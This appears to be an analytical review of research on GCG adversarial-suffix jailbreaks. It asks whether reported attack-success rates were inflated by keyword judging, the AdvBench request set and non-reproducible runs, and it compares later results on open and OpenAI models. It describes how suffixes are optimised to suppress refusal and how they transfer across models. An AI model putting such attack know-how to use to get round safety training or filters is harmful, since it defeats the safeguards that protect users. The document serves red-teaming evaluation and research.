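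They also tested repetition without any attack, sending 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model with one reply per request. But repetition alone probably doesn't explain PaLM-2's 2023 rates, because PaLM-2 never complied with the bare requests.

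Some of those 160 requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it is not a safety failure, but it still raises the measured rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) criticize AdvBench more mildly. They consider its requests repetitive and some of them ambiguous, such as questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. Meade and colleagues counted 25 instructions in the original set that contain the word "bomb". AdvBench success rates therefore cover only a narrow range of requests.

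The judge introduces another error. Suppose that the true success rate is a, that the judge recognizes a share t of the real successes, and that it mistakes a share f of the failures for successes. The expected measured rate is then

t·a + f·(1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models, and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes on one model, the measured success rate is 60%. If it counts 76% and 16% on the other, the measured rate is 46%. The models appear to differ in safety when only the judge's errors differ. Such errors occur in practice, as Beyer and colleagues found that two common judges could disagree by up to 25% on particular attacks.

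### Where the readings are compatible

All three groups can accept that the suffixes transferred. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests that serve as an "existence proof", which show whether a failure can happen, not how often. The claim that a suffix computed on Vicuna can make GPT-4 comply is of this kind. Beyer and colleagues concede that a small test set is informative when the effect is large. On claude-instant-1, a single suffix raised the success rate from zero to 37.6%, far too large a change to be sampling noise.

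Part of the dispute over the word "universal" comes from differing definitions. Zou and colleagues defined a universal suffix as one that works on many requests, whereas Meade and colleagues mean one that works on many models. Meade and colleagues' own results largely support universality in the first sense, since suffixes that worked on models trained by imitation usually worked on new kinds of harmful request too. But Zou and colleagues invited the stronger interpretation when they wrote of a single prompt that consistently defeats several companies' chatbots.

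A shared weakness can also have very uneven effects. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) offer evidence of this in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. Zico Kolter co-wrote both that paper and the 2023 one. They studied four open models, including Vicuna, with 1 billion to 13 billion weights. A model represents each request internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers subtracted the average list for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get the refusal direction. Earlier work had found that adding this direction to a harmless request's representation makes a model refuse, while subtracting it from a harmful one's suppresses refusal.

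For each model, the team computed 100 suffixes on each of 100 harmful requests and tried them on the other requests. It measured how far a suffix pushed the model away from refusal as

push = (r − s) · v

where r represents the request alone, s represents the request with the suffix, and v is the refusal direction. A stronger push went with more success on all four models. In an analysis that also allowed for two other features, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about three on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2.

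Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked on Qwen much more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues call transfer well established but found that it depends on the model, the request and the suffix. These results fit both a common mechanism and the inconsistency that Meade and colleagues observed. However, they come from small open models, and most of the analysis concerns transfer between requests to the same model.

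### Four questions that divide them

The disagreement starts with how the 2023 team counted successes. Meade and colleagues say it searched for refusal phrases, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite the paper as an example of that method. Beyer and colleagues list it among the studies that used human verification. The best evidence would come from carefully judging the original replies again. If nearly all the counted successes were harmful answers, the measurement objection would be much weaker here. If many were evasive or nonsensical, it would be stronger, especially if their share differed between chatbots. The near-zero rates for requests without a suffix do not settle this, because a nonsense suffix can confuse a model into rambling, and a search for refusal phrases would count a rambling reply as a success.

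Another question is whether other researchers get the same rates. Repeating the search many times and testing each suffix on unrelated models would show whether the results were typical or lucky. High rates across most runs and most models with preference training would suggest a general weakness, while success in only a few runs or on a few related models would suggest a local effect. Researchers would also need to check how much the rates depend on the setup. When Beyer and colleagues attacked one Llama model with GCG under several reasonable configurations, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A failure to reproduce the rate for a commercial model is harder to interpret, because the companies received the results before publication and may have changed their models.

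The three groups would also explain the gaps between chatbots differently. Zou and colleagues suspected that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations helped its suffixes work against OpenAI's models. They proposed building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether suffixes made on those would transfer better. A large improvement on Claude would mean that Claude shared the weakness and that the low success rate on it reflected a poor choice of source model. It would also confirm that transfer depends on how closely models are related, which is what we would expect if the effect were local. If preference-trained models consistently resisted suffixes from any source model, that would support Meade and colleagues' explanation. If the gaps shrank once every model got the same number of attempts and an equally accurate judge, they would be partly due to how they were measured.

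Zou and colleagues doubted that companies could ever fully patch jailbreaks, but they acknowledged that newer models had lower success rates, which is some evidence against that view. A good test would be to compute new suffixes after a company has blocked the old ones or trained its model to resist them. Blocking individual strings would be of little use if new searches kept producing suffixes that transferred, but if preference-trained models also withstood the new suffixes, ordinary safety training might already solve much of the problem. The test would need to use the same requests, judge and number of attempts before and after the fix. A low success rate per attempt would not show that the problem was solved, because attackers can keep trying.

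## Whether the way of counting success inflated the rates

Every success rate in the 2023 paper depends on a rule for telling a jailbroken reply from a failed attempt, and researchers disagree about which rule the team used. If the team used the keyword rule, any reply that contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases counted as a success, even if it was nonsense. Later measurements suggest that this rule usually overstates success. Wrongly counted replies tend to make up a modest share of the total on models that comply often and a large share on models that seldom do.

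### Two accounts of the 2023 criterion

Zou and colleagues counted any "reasonable attempt" at a request as a success, so bad instructions from a weak model could still count. They allowed for human judgment but did not say who read the commercial models' replies, how many people read each one, or whether software sorted them first.

Two later teams describe a different procedure. Meade and colleagues call the 2023 metric string-based and "brittle", and they print nearly 30 phrases that mark a reply as a refusal. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, a paper about a variant of GCG, credit the 2023 team with introducing keyword detection. (The first author is Zijun Wang, not the Zifan Wang who co-wrote the 2023 paper.)

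The search may explain part of the disagreement. GCG adds a new request only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. Nobody could read the replies at each of 500 steps, so this check has to be automatic. Wang and colleagues describe keyword detection as the test used during the search. The 2023 team may have used keywords there and had people judge the final results.

People probably did not read every reply, because there were as many as 27,936. The team tried each of the 388 requests in six versions (two baselines and four strings) and collected one reply per prompt from each of four models and eight from PaLM-2. A keyword filter followed by a manual check of doubtful cases would fit both the workload and the team's wording, but this is an inference.

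Zou and colleagues blamed the low success rate of the joined string on GPT-4's requests for clarification, so they must have counted most of those requests as failures. A human reader would have done so, but so would a keyword check if GPT-4 apologized for not understanding or greeted the user, since "Hello!" is on the list that Meade and colleagues print. The explanation shows that somebody looked at GPT-4's replies, but not how the team scored them.

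The paper gives two ensemble rates for GPT-4, 53.6% and 46.9%, and rescoring could also explain the difference. If the team first counted successes by keyword and then removed bad replies by hand, it would have removed 26 of 208 apparent successes. This is a guess, and a second run of the experiment would explain the gap equally well.

People who tried the team's public code were also unsure about the criterion. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / llm-attacks/llm-attacks issues and pull requests*, a list of users' questions and proposed changes, includes entries titled "Evaluation standard" and "About eval", which drew one or two comments each. Another user asked how to calculate the success rate for harmful behaviours, and about a year later that question was still open, with no comments. The criterion behind the commercial rates therefore remains unsettled.

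### What a list of refusal phrases gets wrong

A keyword check searches a reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same reply. It works well when a chatbot either complies outright or declines in a stock phrase, but many replies to suffix attacks fall between the two. The result can also depend on whether the check covers the whole reply or only the beginning.

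| What the reply does | Keyword check of the opening | Keyword check of the whole reply | Reader who follows the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the user meant, without apologizing | success | success | failure |
| Agrees to help, then refuses | success | failure | failure |
| Discusses the topic but argues against the harmful aim | success | success | failure |
| Apologizes, then complies in full | failure | failure | success |
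| Complies in full, then says "I cannot condone" this | success | failure | success |

A false positive is a reply that the check wrongly counts as a success, such as a confused, off-topic or harmless reply that contains no listed phrase. *“Not Aligned” is Not “Malicious”* (2024), a paper about such errors, gives the example of a chatbot that responds to a hateful prompt by advocating against hate.

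GCG is especially likely to produce false positives when a check looks only at the opening words of a reply, because the search makes an agreeable opening as probable as it can. Wang and colleagues point out that a GCG suffix can elicit the first few words of the target and still fail, because the model goes on to refuse. A keyword check limited to the opening would count that reply as a success, so the resulting rate partly measures how well the search met its objective rather than how often the attacker got an answer.

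A false negative is a reply that complies but contains a listed phrase. The list that Meade and colleagues print includes the words "illegal" and "unethical". Since AdvBench consists largely of requests for help with crimes, a chatbot could fully explain how to commit one, mention that it is illegal and be counted as refusing. The list also includes "As an", which can begin a sentence that isn't a refusal, and "I'm just", which could easily occur in a requested scam message.

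In the Llama-2 conversation in the 2023 paper, the result depends on how much of the reply is checked. The model set out a far-fetched plan in six steps and then added that it could not condone harm to innocent people. The reply would count as a refusal if the whole text were checked, because it contains "I cannot", but as a success if only the opening were checked. It was a success by the standard of a reasonable attempt.

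Two laboratories that both claim to use the 2023 metric can judge the same reply differently. Meade and colleagues search replies of at most 64 tokens (roughly 50 words), whereas Wang and colleagues check only the first few words. They also look for different refusal phrases. Wang and colleagues' list contains "I can't", so the reply "I can't help with that" counts as a refusal. Meade and colleagues' list has only "I can't provide" and "I can't assist", so the same reply would count as a jailbreak.

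Some replies would be hard to classify by any method. In the published Bard conversation, the chatbot named three ways humanity might be destroyed before it turned to peaceful measures. The reply contains no phrase from either list, so a keyword check would count it as a success. A person looking for a reasonable attempt would probably agree, because Bard began with what the user had asked for. Yet the "plan" contained nothing an attacker could use, and its examples included an asteroid impact and a supervolcanic eruption, which nobody can bring about. A yes-or-no verdict counts this reply the same as working instructions.

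### Judges that read for meaning

Most researchers now use a judge model, a language model that takes the request and the reply and classifies the attack as a success or a failure. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing how well language models resist attack, describes this method as the de facto standard and attributes its popularity to low cost and scalability. A judge model can detect an irrelevant answer or a late refusal, which a list of phrases cannot do reliably.

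The verdict still depends on the instructions the judge receives. Wang and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge, with rules borrowed from a red-teaming competition. These rules exclude vague or very short answers and replies that merely discuss the harmful behaviour. A reply that complies still counts if it includes warnings. If the request is for a program, the reply must contain actual code, though the code may have errors.

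These rules are somewhat stricter than "a reasonable attempt", which sets no minimum for detail. So when the GPT-4 judge gives a lower rate than the keyword check, part of the difference may come from a narrower definition of success rather than from keyword errors.

Meade and colleagues used a different judge, Llama Guard, an open model trained to label content as harmful or harmless. They acknowledge not testing whether a harmful reply was relevant to the request. If a suffix made a chatbot produce abuse when the user had asked about hacking, Llama Guard could still count the reply as a success. It should exclude many of the harmless replies that a keyword check counts as successes, but not all of the off-topic ones.

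They also subtract the success rate without a suffix from the rate with one, to remove the effect of requests that a model would have answered anyway. This would lower the 2023 rate for the best short suffix on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 26.5%. The rates for PaLM-2 and the two Claude models would not change, because those models complied with none of the requests without a suffix.

### The same attacks scored both ways

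Wang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of the two methods, because they used both to score GCG suffixes on commercial models. They made the suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a larger open model, and tested them on 100 AdvBench requests at a temperature of 0. The table's last column gives the gap between the two counts as a share of keyword successes.

| Target model | Source model | Keyword rate | GPT-4 judge | Gap as a share of keyword successes |
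|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Llama-2 | 49% | 40% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Mixtral | 19% | 11% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | Llama-2 | 82% | 74% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | Mixtral | 56% | 45% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | Llama-2 | 87% | 82% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | Mixtral | 55% | 43% | 22% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Llama-2 | 9% | 3% | 67% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Mixtral | 1% | 1% | 0% |
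| Gemini Pro | Llama-2 | 24% | 15% | 38% |
| Gemini Pro | Mixtral | 7% | 5% | 29% |

The keyword rate was at least as high as the judge's rate here and in all eight of their other tests of GCG suffixes on commercial models. The gap was usually a larger share of the keyword rate where the attack seldom worked, because there were more failed replies to mistake for successes and fewer real successes. Anyone relying on keywords would have reported a small transfer effect on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where the Llama-2 suffixes had a keyword rate of 12% but the judge found no successes.

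The team was promoting a method that competed with GCG, so it had some interest in showing that GCG's successes were often false. But on the commercial models in its main comparison, the average keyword rate exceeded the average judge rate by nearly as much for its own method (6.0 percentage points) as for GCG (6.4).

The totals also don't show every error. When the keyword check counts 49 successes and the judge counts 40, the judge must have rejected at least nine of the 49, but it may have rejected 15 and accepted six that the keyword check missed. The table therefore shows that false negatives did not outnumber false positives, but not that there were no false negatives.

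The two methods can also rank models differently. When Wang and colleagues attacked open models directly, the keyword rate was 50% on Llama-3-8B and 47% on Llama-2-13B, so the newer model looked slightly easier to attack. The GPT-4 judge's rates were 42% and 47%, which reverses the order. Differences of a few replies in 100 are well within the noise, but on Gemma-7B, a small Google model, the keyword rate was 27 points higher than the judge's, at 90% compared with 63%.

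In one test, the team gave Llama-3-8B a hidden instruction to avoid harmful content and let the search run for 1,000 steps instead of 500. The keyword rate rose from 50% to 67%, whereas the judge's rate fell from 42% to 35%, so whether the attack seemed to become more or less successful depended on the method of counting. The test can't isolate the effect of the instruction because the search was also longer.

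The gap between the keyword rate and the judge's rate depends on the attack as well as the model. On Llama-2-7B, the keyword rate for GCG was three points higher than the judge's, at 51% against 48%. For AutoDAN, another automated attack, it was 21 points higher, at 56% against 35%. A correction estimated from one attack on one model therefore can't safely be applied to a different attack or model.

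Wang and colleagues also ran a test closer to the 2023 design. For each of seven open models, they optimized one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. The average success rate was 91.0% by keywords and 80.3% according to the judge. However, they had run each search ten times and kept the suffix with the highest keyword rate on the original 25 requests. This may have widened the gap by favouring suffixes that suppress refusal phrases without producing useful answers.

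Comparing rates from different papers also risks mixing up different tests. *GuidedBench* (2025), an analysis of how researchers evaluated 35 jailbreak methods, reports large differences in their setups. For example, it contrasts the 45.4% that AutoDAN's developers reported for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the 57.0% in Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper. But the 57.0% is how often GCG made the model repeat a prescribed harmful sentence exactly. For harmful requests, Zou and colleagues reported 56% when they optimized a suffix for each request and 84% when they tried a universal suffix on new requests. The 45.4% needs to be compared with the rate from whichever of these tests AutoDAN's developers repeated.

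### How far a correction could move the rates

If the proportions of false positives and false negatives were known, correcting a keyword rate would be simple. Let P be the share of requests counted as successes, w the share of those successes that are false, and m the share of the remaining requests on which the model complied without the check noticing. Then

true rate = P(1 − w) + (1 − P)m

Suppose that the 2023 team used keywords for GPT-4's ensemble rate of 46.9%, that 20% of the counted successes were false and that the check missed 5% of the rest. The true rate would be

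0.469 × 0.80 + 0.531 × 0.05 ≈ 0.402

or about 40.2%. In terms of requests, roughly 36 of the 182 successes would disappear and ten others would take their place.

The 5% is an assumption, but Wang and colleagues' results lend some support to the 20%. In the three tests on commercial models with keyword rates of 49% to 56%, the gap was 18% to 22% of the keyword successes. However, those tests were on GPT-3.5, and the gap already allows for replies that the keyword check missed. Reducing GPT-4's 46.9% by that proportion gives 37% to 38%.

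For GPT-3.5, the best comparisons are the two tests with keyword rates of 82% and 87%, where the gap was 6% and 10% of the total. Reductions of that size would lower the 2023 ensemble rate from 86.6% to between 78% and 82%, so GPT-3.5 would still have complied with most of the requests.

Correcting the count can also raise a success rate. If only 2% of GPT-4's counted successes were false and 5% of its counted failures were actually successes, the true rate would be 48.6%, slightly above the reported one. The check is more likely to miss successes if its list contains words such as "illegal", particularly if it covers the whole reply and the chatbot tends to add warnings.

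The original assumptions give an implausible result for Claude 2. If 20% of its counted successes were wrong (w) and 5% of its apparent failures were really successes (m), its success rate would rise from 2.1% to 6.6%. That would mean 19 of its 380 apparent failures were successes that nobody noticed, when only eight successes were counted. A model with few real successes has few to miss, so its m should be close to zero. The error rates need to be estimated separately for each model.

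Counting errors would have to be very large to explain the transfer to GPT-4. The plain instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" succeeded on 51 requests and the ensemble on 182. Even if all 51 baseline successes were real, 131 of the ensemble's 182, or 72%, would have to be false to bring it down to the same level. In Wang and colleagues' results for the Llama-2 suffixes on GPT-4, the gap was nearly that large as a share of the keyword successes, but there were only nine keyword successes. When they tried GCG suffixes on commercial models and the keyword rate was above 40%, the gap never exceeded 22%. On open models it reached 48% in one test, still well below 72%.

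PaLM-2 is more exposed to false positives, because one bad verdict among eight replies would be enough to count a success. Suppose that PaLM-2 never complied with a certain request, but that a keyword check had a 2% chance of misreading each reply as a success. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.98^8 ≈ 15%

with one string, and about 48% over the 32 replies to all four strings. For a model that gave one reply to each string, it would be about 8%. PaLM-2's zero rate on bare requests can't rule this out, since those prompts did not end in gibberish.

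Zou and colleagues report no control test in which they replaced the optimized suffix with random text of the same length. Random text might confuse a chatbot just as much, but it would not be designed to make the chatbot comply. If such a test had produced almost no counted successes, confusion alone could not explain the results, whichever criterion the team used.

Meade and colleagues' reproduction of the transfer to GPT-3.5 does not remove the uncertainty either, because the results they cite for it use the string-based metric and would be subject to the same errors, if there are any.

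### What AdvBench averages over

Even a perfect judge would only measure how often a chatbot complied with the requests in the test set. The uncensored Vicuna model that wrote most of AdvBench did so by continuing short lists of examples, a method that tends to produce variations on them. (The set has since grown slightly from 500 instructions, or that figure was rounded: Wang and colleagues count 520.)

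Of the 15 instructions printed in the 2023 paper, five ask for malicious software or help with breaking into computer systems, and three concern stolen or fake identities. Zou and colleagues chose these 15 as illustrations, so they may not reflect the exact mix in the full set. Meade and colleagues used a subset of 50 requests that another team had selected, because of concerns about the full set's lack of variety.

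An average over such a set gives the most weight to the subjects that the generating model repeated most. The 25 instructions that contain the word "bomb" can have only a limited effect. If they were as common among the 388 test requests as in the full set, there would be about 19 of them. The success rate against a chatbot that refused all 19 would be at most five percentage points lower than against one that answered them all, if the two treated everything else alike. Repetition across many subjects could matter more, but whether it would raise or lower the rates is unknown, because that depends on whether the repeated subjects are the ones that a chatbot refuses most firmly.

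A success also means different things for different requests. Almost any chatbot can write a social media post that encourages drunk driving, and the post is harmful as soon as it is written. The 2023 models probably couldn't write malware that could disable a power grid, so their "reasonable attempts" may have contained nothing that worked. AdvBench counts each as one success. The rates therefore measure compliance much better than they measure danger.

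Repetition among the requests could also make a suffix seem more universal than it is. The 25 requests used in the search came from the same source as the test requests, and some of the test requests may be near copies of them. Meade and colleagues' results suggest that this overlap was not the main reason the suffixes worked on new requests. They optimized suffixes directly on four models that had learned to refuse by imitation, using 25 requests from the more varied subset. On all four, the suffixes did better on the remaining 25 requests than on those used in the search. Among the other collections they tried, the success rate was markedly lower only on the questions from Anthropic's training data.

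Another possible flaw in AdvBench is a mismatch between its requests and the affirmative openings paired with them, which appears in a user's report listed on Ecosyste.ms. A faulty pair could misdirect the search for suffixes, which is optimized to produce that opening, but it would not affect how the finished suffixes were scored on commercial models.

Repeated requests also make the rates less precise than the number 388 suggests. If requests come in groups of k similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes within a group, the set carries about as much information as

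388 / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent requests. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, which are guesses for illustration, this comes to 129. The margin of error for GPT-4's ensemble rate would grow from about five percentage points to nearly nine. The gap of 40 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would still be far too large to blame on the choice of requests. The difference of five points between the two best short suffixes on GPT-4, however, could easily depend on which subjects the uncensored Vicuna model had repeated.

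## Whether others obtained the same rates

Nobody can now repeat the 2023 experiment exactly on the commercial models, because the companies have changed them and a new search would produce different suffixes. Several teams have instead computed their own suffixes with GCG and tested them on open models or later versions of OpenAI's models. They confirmed that suffixes can transfer, including to GPT-3.5, but most of their rates are well below those of 2023, and they found almost no transfer to GPT-4.

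### What limits a repeat

Zou and colleagues shared their results with the companies before publication, so the companies could react before outsiders could check the rates. A company could train its model to resist the suffixes, block particular strings or filter unusual text without announcing it. A low success rate measured after July 2023 could therefore mean either that the attack was always weak or that the company had quickly fixed the problem.

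The paper's rates for OpenAI's models are for gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314, which OpenAI has since replaced. Later teams tested successors such as GPT-4-0613, named for 13 June 2023. The paper appeared about six weeks after that date, so OpenAI probably had not trained this version against the suffixes unless the paper's researchers contacted the company well before publication. OpenAI could still have added a filter around the model later.

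*JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark of jailbreaks and defences, tested GCG against a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, as it does to most GCG suffixes. With the filter in place, GCG's success rate was 3% on Vicuna, 1% on Llama-2, and zero on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a company added such a filter without announcing it, the suffixes would appear to fail even if the model itself was as vulnerable as before.

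Later teams also tested different suffixes, because Zou and colleagues printed few of theirs in full, to limit harm, and each run of the search produces a different one.

The way a team summarizes its runs can make a large difference. Suppose that one search in three produces a suffix that works on 90% of requests and that the other two produce useless ones. The chance that three searches include at least one good suffix is

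1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%

Two teams could therefore report different rates and both be correct, because the best of three suffixes will usually score 90%, while the average over many searches will be about 30%.

Users' questions on the public page for the 2023 code suggest that people had trouble repeating the work, but they don't show how often the suffixes failed.

### Nine suffixes on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) revised their paper on universal triggers and retitled it *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. In it, they concentrated on open models, which no company can alter after a researcher has downloaded them. They used three sets of source models that had produced transferable suffixes in 2023: Vicuna-7B alone, the two Vicuna models, and the two Vicuna models with the two Guanaco models. They ran the search three times on each set and tested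 the resulting nine suffixes on 13 models.

Six of the 13 models had gone through preference training: two Gemma models from Google, two Llama-2 chat models from Meta and two versions of the Starling chatbot. The other seven were the four source models plus Koala-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5-7B.

Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge and scored each suffix by its gain over the bare requests, counting negative gains as zero. They tested each suffix on the same 25 requests they had used to find it, which favoured the attack in one respect, so unfamiliar requests can't explain the failures.

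On all six preference-trained models, the mean gain was close to zero for every set of source models. Results on the other models were mixed. Suffixes from two of the three sets had some success on MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes made on Vicuna alone also worked on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. But OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted the suffixes despite having no preference training, and some suffixes failed even on the Guanaco models.

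System messages, which are instructions placed before the conversation, may account for part of this pattern. Meade and colleagues used them to instruct the Llama-2, Starling and OpenChat models to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, but instructed Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT only to be helpful or polite. This could explain why OpenChat was an exception. It can't explain the whole result, because the Gemma models received no system message and also resisted.

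The team then tried to make transferable suffixes on the preference-trained models themselves. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the success rate on that model by an average of 29.3 percentage points but had no effect on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat. Suffixes made on the 13B model raised its success rate by only 4.0 points and did not raise the 7B model's. The clearest transfer was from the beta version of Starling to the alpha version. Beta's suffixes raised the success rate on alpha by 48.0 points, more than the 40.0 points from alpha's own suffixes, but alpha's suffixes did not raise the rate on beta.

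Averaging alone doesn't explain the poor results. In a further test, Meade and colleagues made 63 suffixes on 21 sets of source models and picked the set that transferred best to each target. They still saw almost no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling beta, though Koala-7B remained highly vulnerable.

Meade and colleagues also tried two other automated attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, and again found inconsistent transfer, with the worst results on the preference-trained models. They had trouble reproducing even BEAST's direct attack. Its developers had reported an 84.4% success rate on new requests to Vicuna-7B, but Meade and colleagues averaged 35.8%, with a spread of about 24 points either way. GCG is therefore not the only attack whose success rate depends heavily on the run.

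### The 2023 test with its original settings

Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the 2023 test with its original settings, because their main experiment used different requests, a different judge and a different search length. They ran three searches of 500 steps on the two Vicuna and two Guanaco models, using 25 randomly chosen AdvBench requests. Then they tried the suffixes on 388 new requests, scored the replies with the keyword criterion and reported the best suffix for each model. The table gives the success rates in percent.

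| Model | Used in the search | No suffix, 2023 | No suffix, repeat | Best suffix, 2023 | Best suffix, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | yes | 1.0 | 1.8 | 91.8 | 91.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | yes | 3.0 | 0.3 | 95.5 | 83.2 |
| Guanaco-7B | yes | 23.0 | 13.4 | 89.0 | 94.6 |
| MPT-7B-Chat | no | 9.0 | 7.2 | 65.3 | 87.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | no | – | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |

Three of the five models had been used in the search, so the agreement on them confirms that GCG works on its source models but not that the suffixes transfer. MPT-7B-Chat is the only model outside the search for which both teams reported a rate. Its success rate was 22 percentage points higher in the repeat than in the original. Meade and colleagues attribute such differences to the random choice of the 25 requests, though the random seed of the search could have a similar effect.

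The best of the three suffixes worked on none of the 388 requests when tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zou and colleagues listed this model as a transfer target and said in their abstract that the attack elicits objectionable content from it, but, as Meade and colleagues point out, Zou and colleagues reported no transfer rate for it. The keyword criterion is unlikely to explain the zero, since it usually overstates success.

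The length of the search can't explain the lack of transfer either. In their main experiment, Meade and colleagues ran the search for about 1,730 steps on average, which may have reduced transfer by overfitting the suffixes to their source models. But the repeat used 500 steps, as in 2023, and the suffixes still didn't transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Meade and colleagues conclude that they disagree with the 2023 paper mainly because they tested a wider range of models, not because their methods differed. The results on open models support this. When both teams tested the same model with the same settings, both found high success rates. The success rate of zero came from a model for which Zou and colleagues had published no rate.

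On commercial models, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

### Later measurements on OpenAI's models

*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) gives the most detailed later figures. As a baseline for the new attack they were proposing, Liao and Sun used GCG to make a suffix on the two Vicuna and two Guanaco models, as Zou and colleagues had done for their third suffix. They tested it on 50 AdvBench requests. To reduce false positives, they combined a keyword check with several judge models, including GPT-4, and then checked the apparent successes by hand.

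The suffix succeeded on three of the 50 requests to GPT-3.5-0613, six to GPT-3.5-0125 (a version from January 2024) and none to GPT-4-0613. Liao and Sun also saved the best suffix found at each stage of the search, which gave them 140 suffixes to try on every request. At least one of these worked on 14 requests to the older GPT-3.5 version, 28 to the newer one and one to GPT-4.

In *JailbreakBench*, suffixes made on Vicuna succeeded on 4% of requests to GPT-4. Another attack in the benchmark succeeded on 78%, so GPT-4 was still easy to jailbreak by other means, and the low rate reflects how poorly the suffixes transferred.

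*GUARD* (2024), a paper about a rival attack, reports a higher rate for ChatGPT. The researchers used GCG to attack Vicuna-13B, saved a jailbreak for each question, and then tried the same prompts on other models. The success rate fell from 80.8% on Vicuna-13B to 23.2% on ChatGPT.

The table compares these results with those of 2023.

| Target version | Team or benchmark | Suffixes | Attempts per request | Judge | Success rate |
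|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | Zou and colleagues | 1 | 1 | "reasonable attempt" | 47.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | Zou and colleagues | 4 | up to 4 | "reasonable attempt" | 86.6% |
| GPT-3.5-0613 | Liao and Sun | 1 | 1 | several, plus a check by hand | 6% |
| GPT-3.5-0613 | Liao and Sun | 140 | up to 140 | several, plus a check by hand | 28% |
| GPT-3.5-0125 | Liao and Sun | 1 | 1 | several, plus a check by hand | 12% |
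| GPT-3.5-0125 | Liao and Sun | 140 | up to 140 | several, plus a check by hand | 56% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Meade and colleagues | 3 per set of source models | 1 per suffix | keywords | transfer reproduced |
| ChatGPT | *GUARD* | saved for each question | – | – | 23.2% |
| gpt-4-0314 | Zou and colleagues | 1 | 1 | "reasonable attempt" | 29.1% |
| gpt-4-0314 | Zou and colleagues | 4 | up to 4 | "reasonable attempt" | 46.9% |
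| GPT-4-0613 | Liao and Sun | 1 | 1 | several, plus a check by hand | 0% |
| GPT-4-0613 | Liao and Sun | 140 | up to 140 | several, plus a check by hand | 2% |
| GPT-4 | Meade and colleagues | 3 per set of source models | 1 per suffix | keywords | little transfer |
| GPT-4 | *JailbreakBench* | from Vicuna | – | – | 4% |

Liao and Sun and the GUARD team were each promoting an attack of their own, so both stood to gain from a weak GCG baseline. Meade and colleagues had no rival attack to promote, and they also saw little transfer to GPT-4.

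All these rates are for OpenAI's models, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 2023 rates for PaLM-2 and Claude. The closest later comparison for PaLM-2 is the *AttnGCG* test on Gemini, but Gemini is a different model, and it gave one reply per request, compared with eight for PaLM-2.

*HarmBench* (2024) tested 18 attack methods on 33 models within a single framework. Its developers, who include Andy Zou and Zifan Wang from the 2023 team, had found that earlier evaluations were hard to compare and didn't measure attacks reliably enough. According to Liao and Sun, GCG was the most effective method in that comparison, ahead of AutoDAN. This supports GCG's standing as a strong attack overall, but the ranking doesn't show how often a suffix made on one model works on another.

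### How much the set-up explains

The fairest comparison with Liao and Sun's single suffix is the 2023 suffix from the same four source models. That suffix succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5. Liao and Sun's rates of 6% and 12% are far lower, but they used harder requests and a stricter judge.

Results in the same paper give an estimate of how much the harder requests lowered the success rate. Liao and Sun drew their 50 requests from a pool of 100, and an earlier attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat had failed on 56 of the 100. An ordinary universal GCG suffix succeeded against that model on 39 of the 100 requests but only 15 of the 56 hard ones, which leaves 24 of the other 44, or 55%. Including the hard requests therefore lowered the rate from about 55% to 39%, a relative reduction of roughly 29%.

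The choice of judge probably mattered somewhat less. In the *AttnGCG* tests on commercial models with keyword rates above 40%, the GPT-4 judge gave rates up to 22% lower than the keyword check. Applying both reductions to the 2023 rate gives

0.474 × 0.78 × 0.71 ≈ 26%

or about 13 successes in 50 requests, compared with the three and six that Liao and Sun counted. This is a rough estimate, because it assumes that the 2023 team relied on keywords and that GPT-3.5 finds the same requests hard as Llama-2 does. It suggests that the requests and the judge explain about half of the gap and that something else explains the rest.

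OpenAI's updates are probably not the main reason for the remaining difference on GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues tested the same two versions, and their Llama-2 suffixes still worked on 40% and 82% of requests according to the GPT-4 judge. Both teams had more success on the newer version, whereas steady patching would have reduced it. More likely, Liao and Sun's single search ended with a suffix that transferred poorly, since many of the suffixes saved during the search worked where the final one did not.

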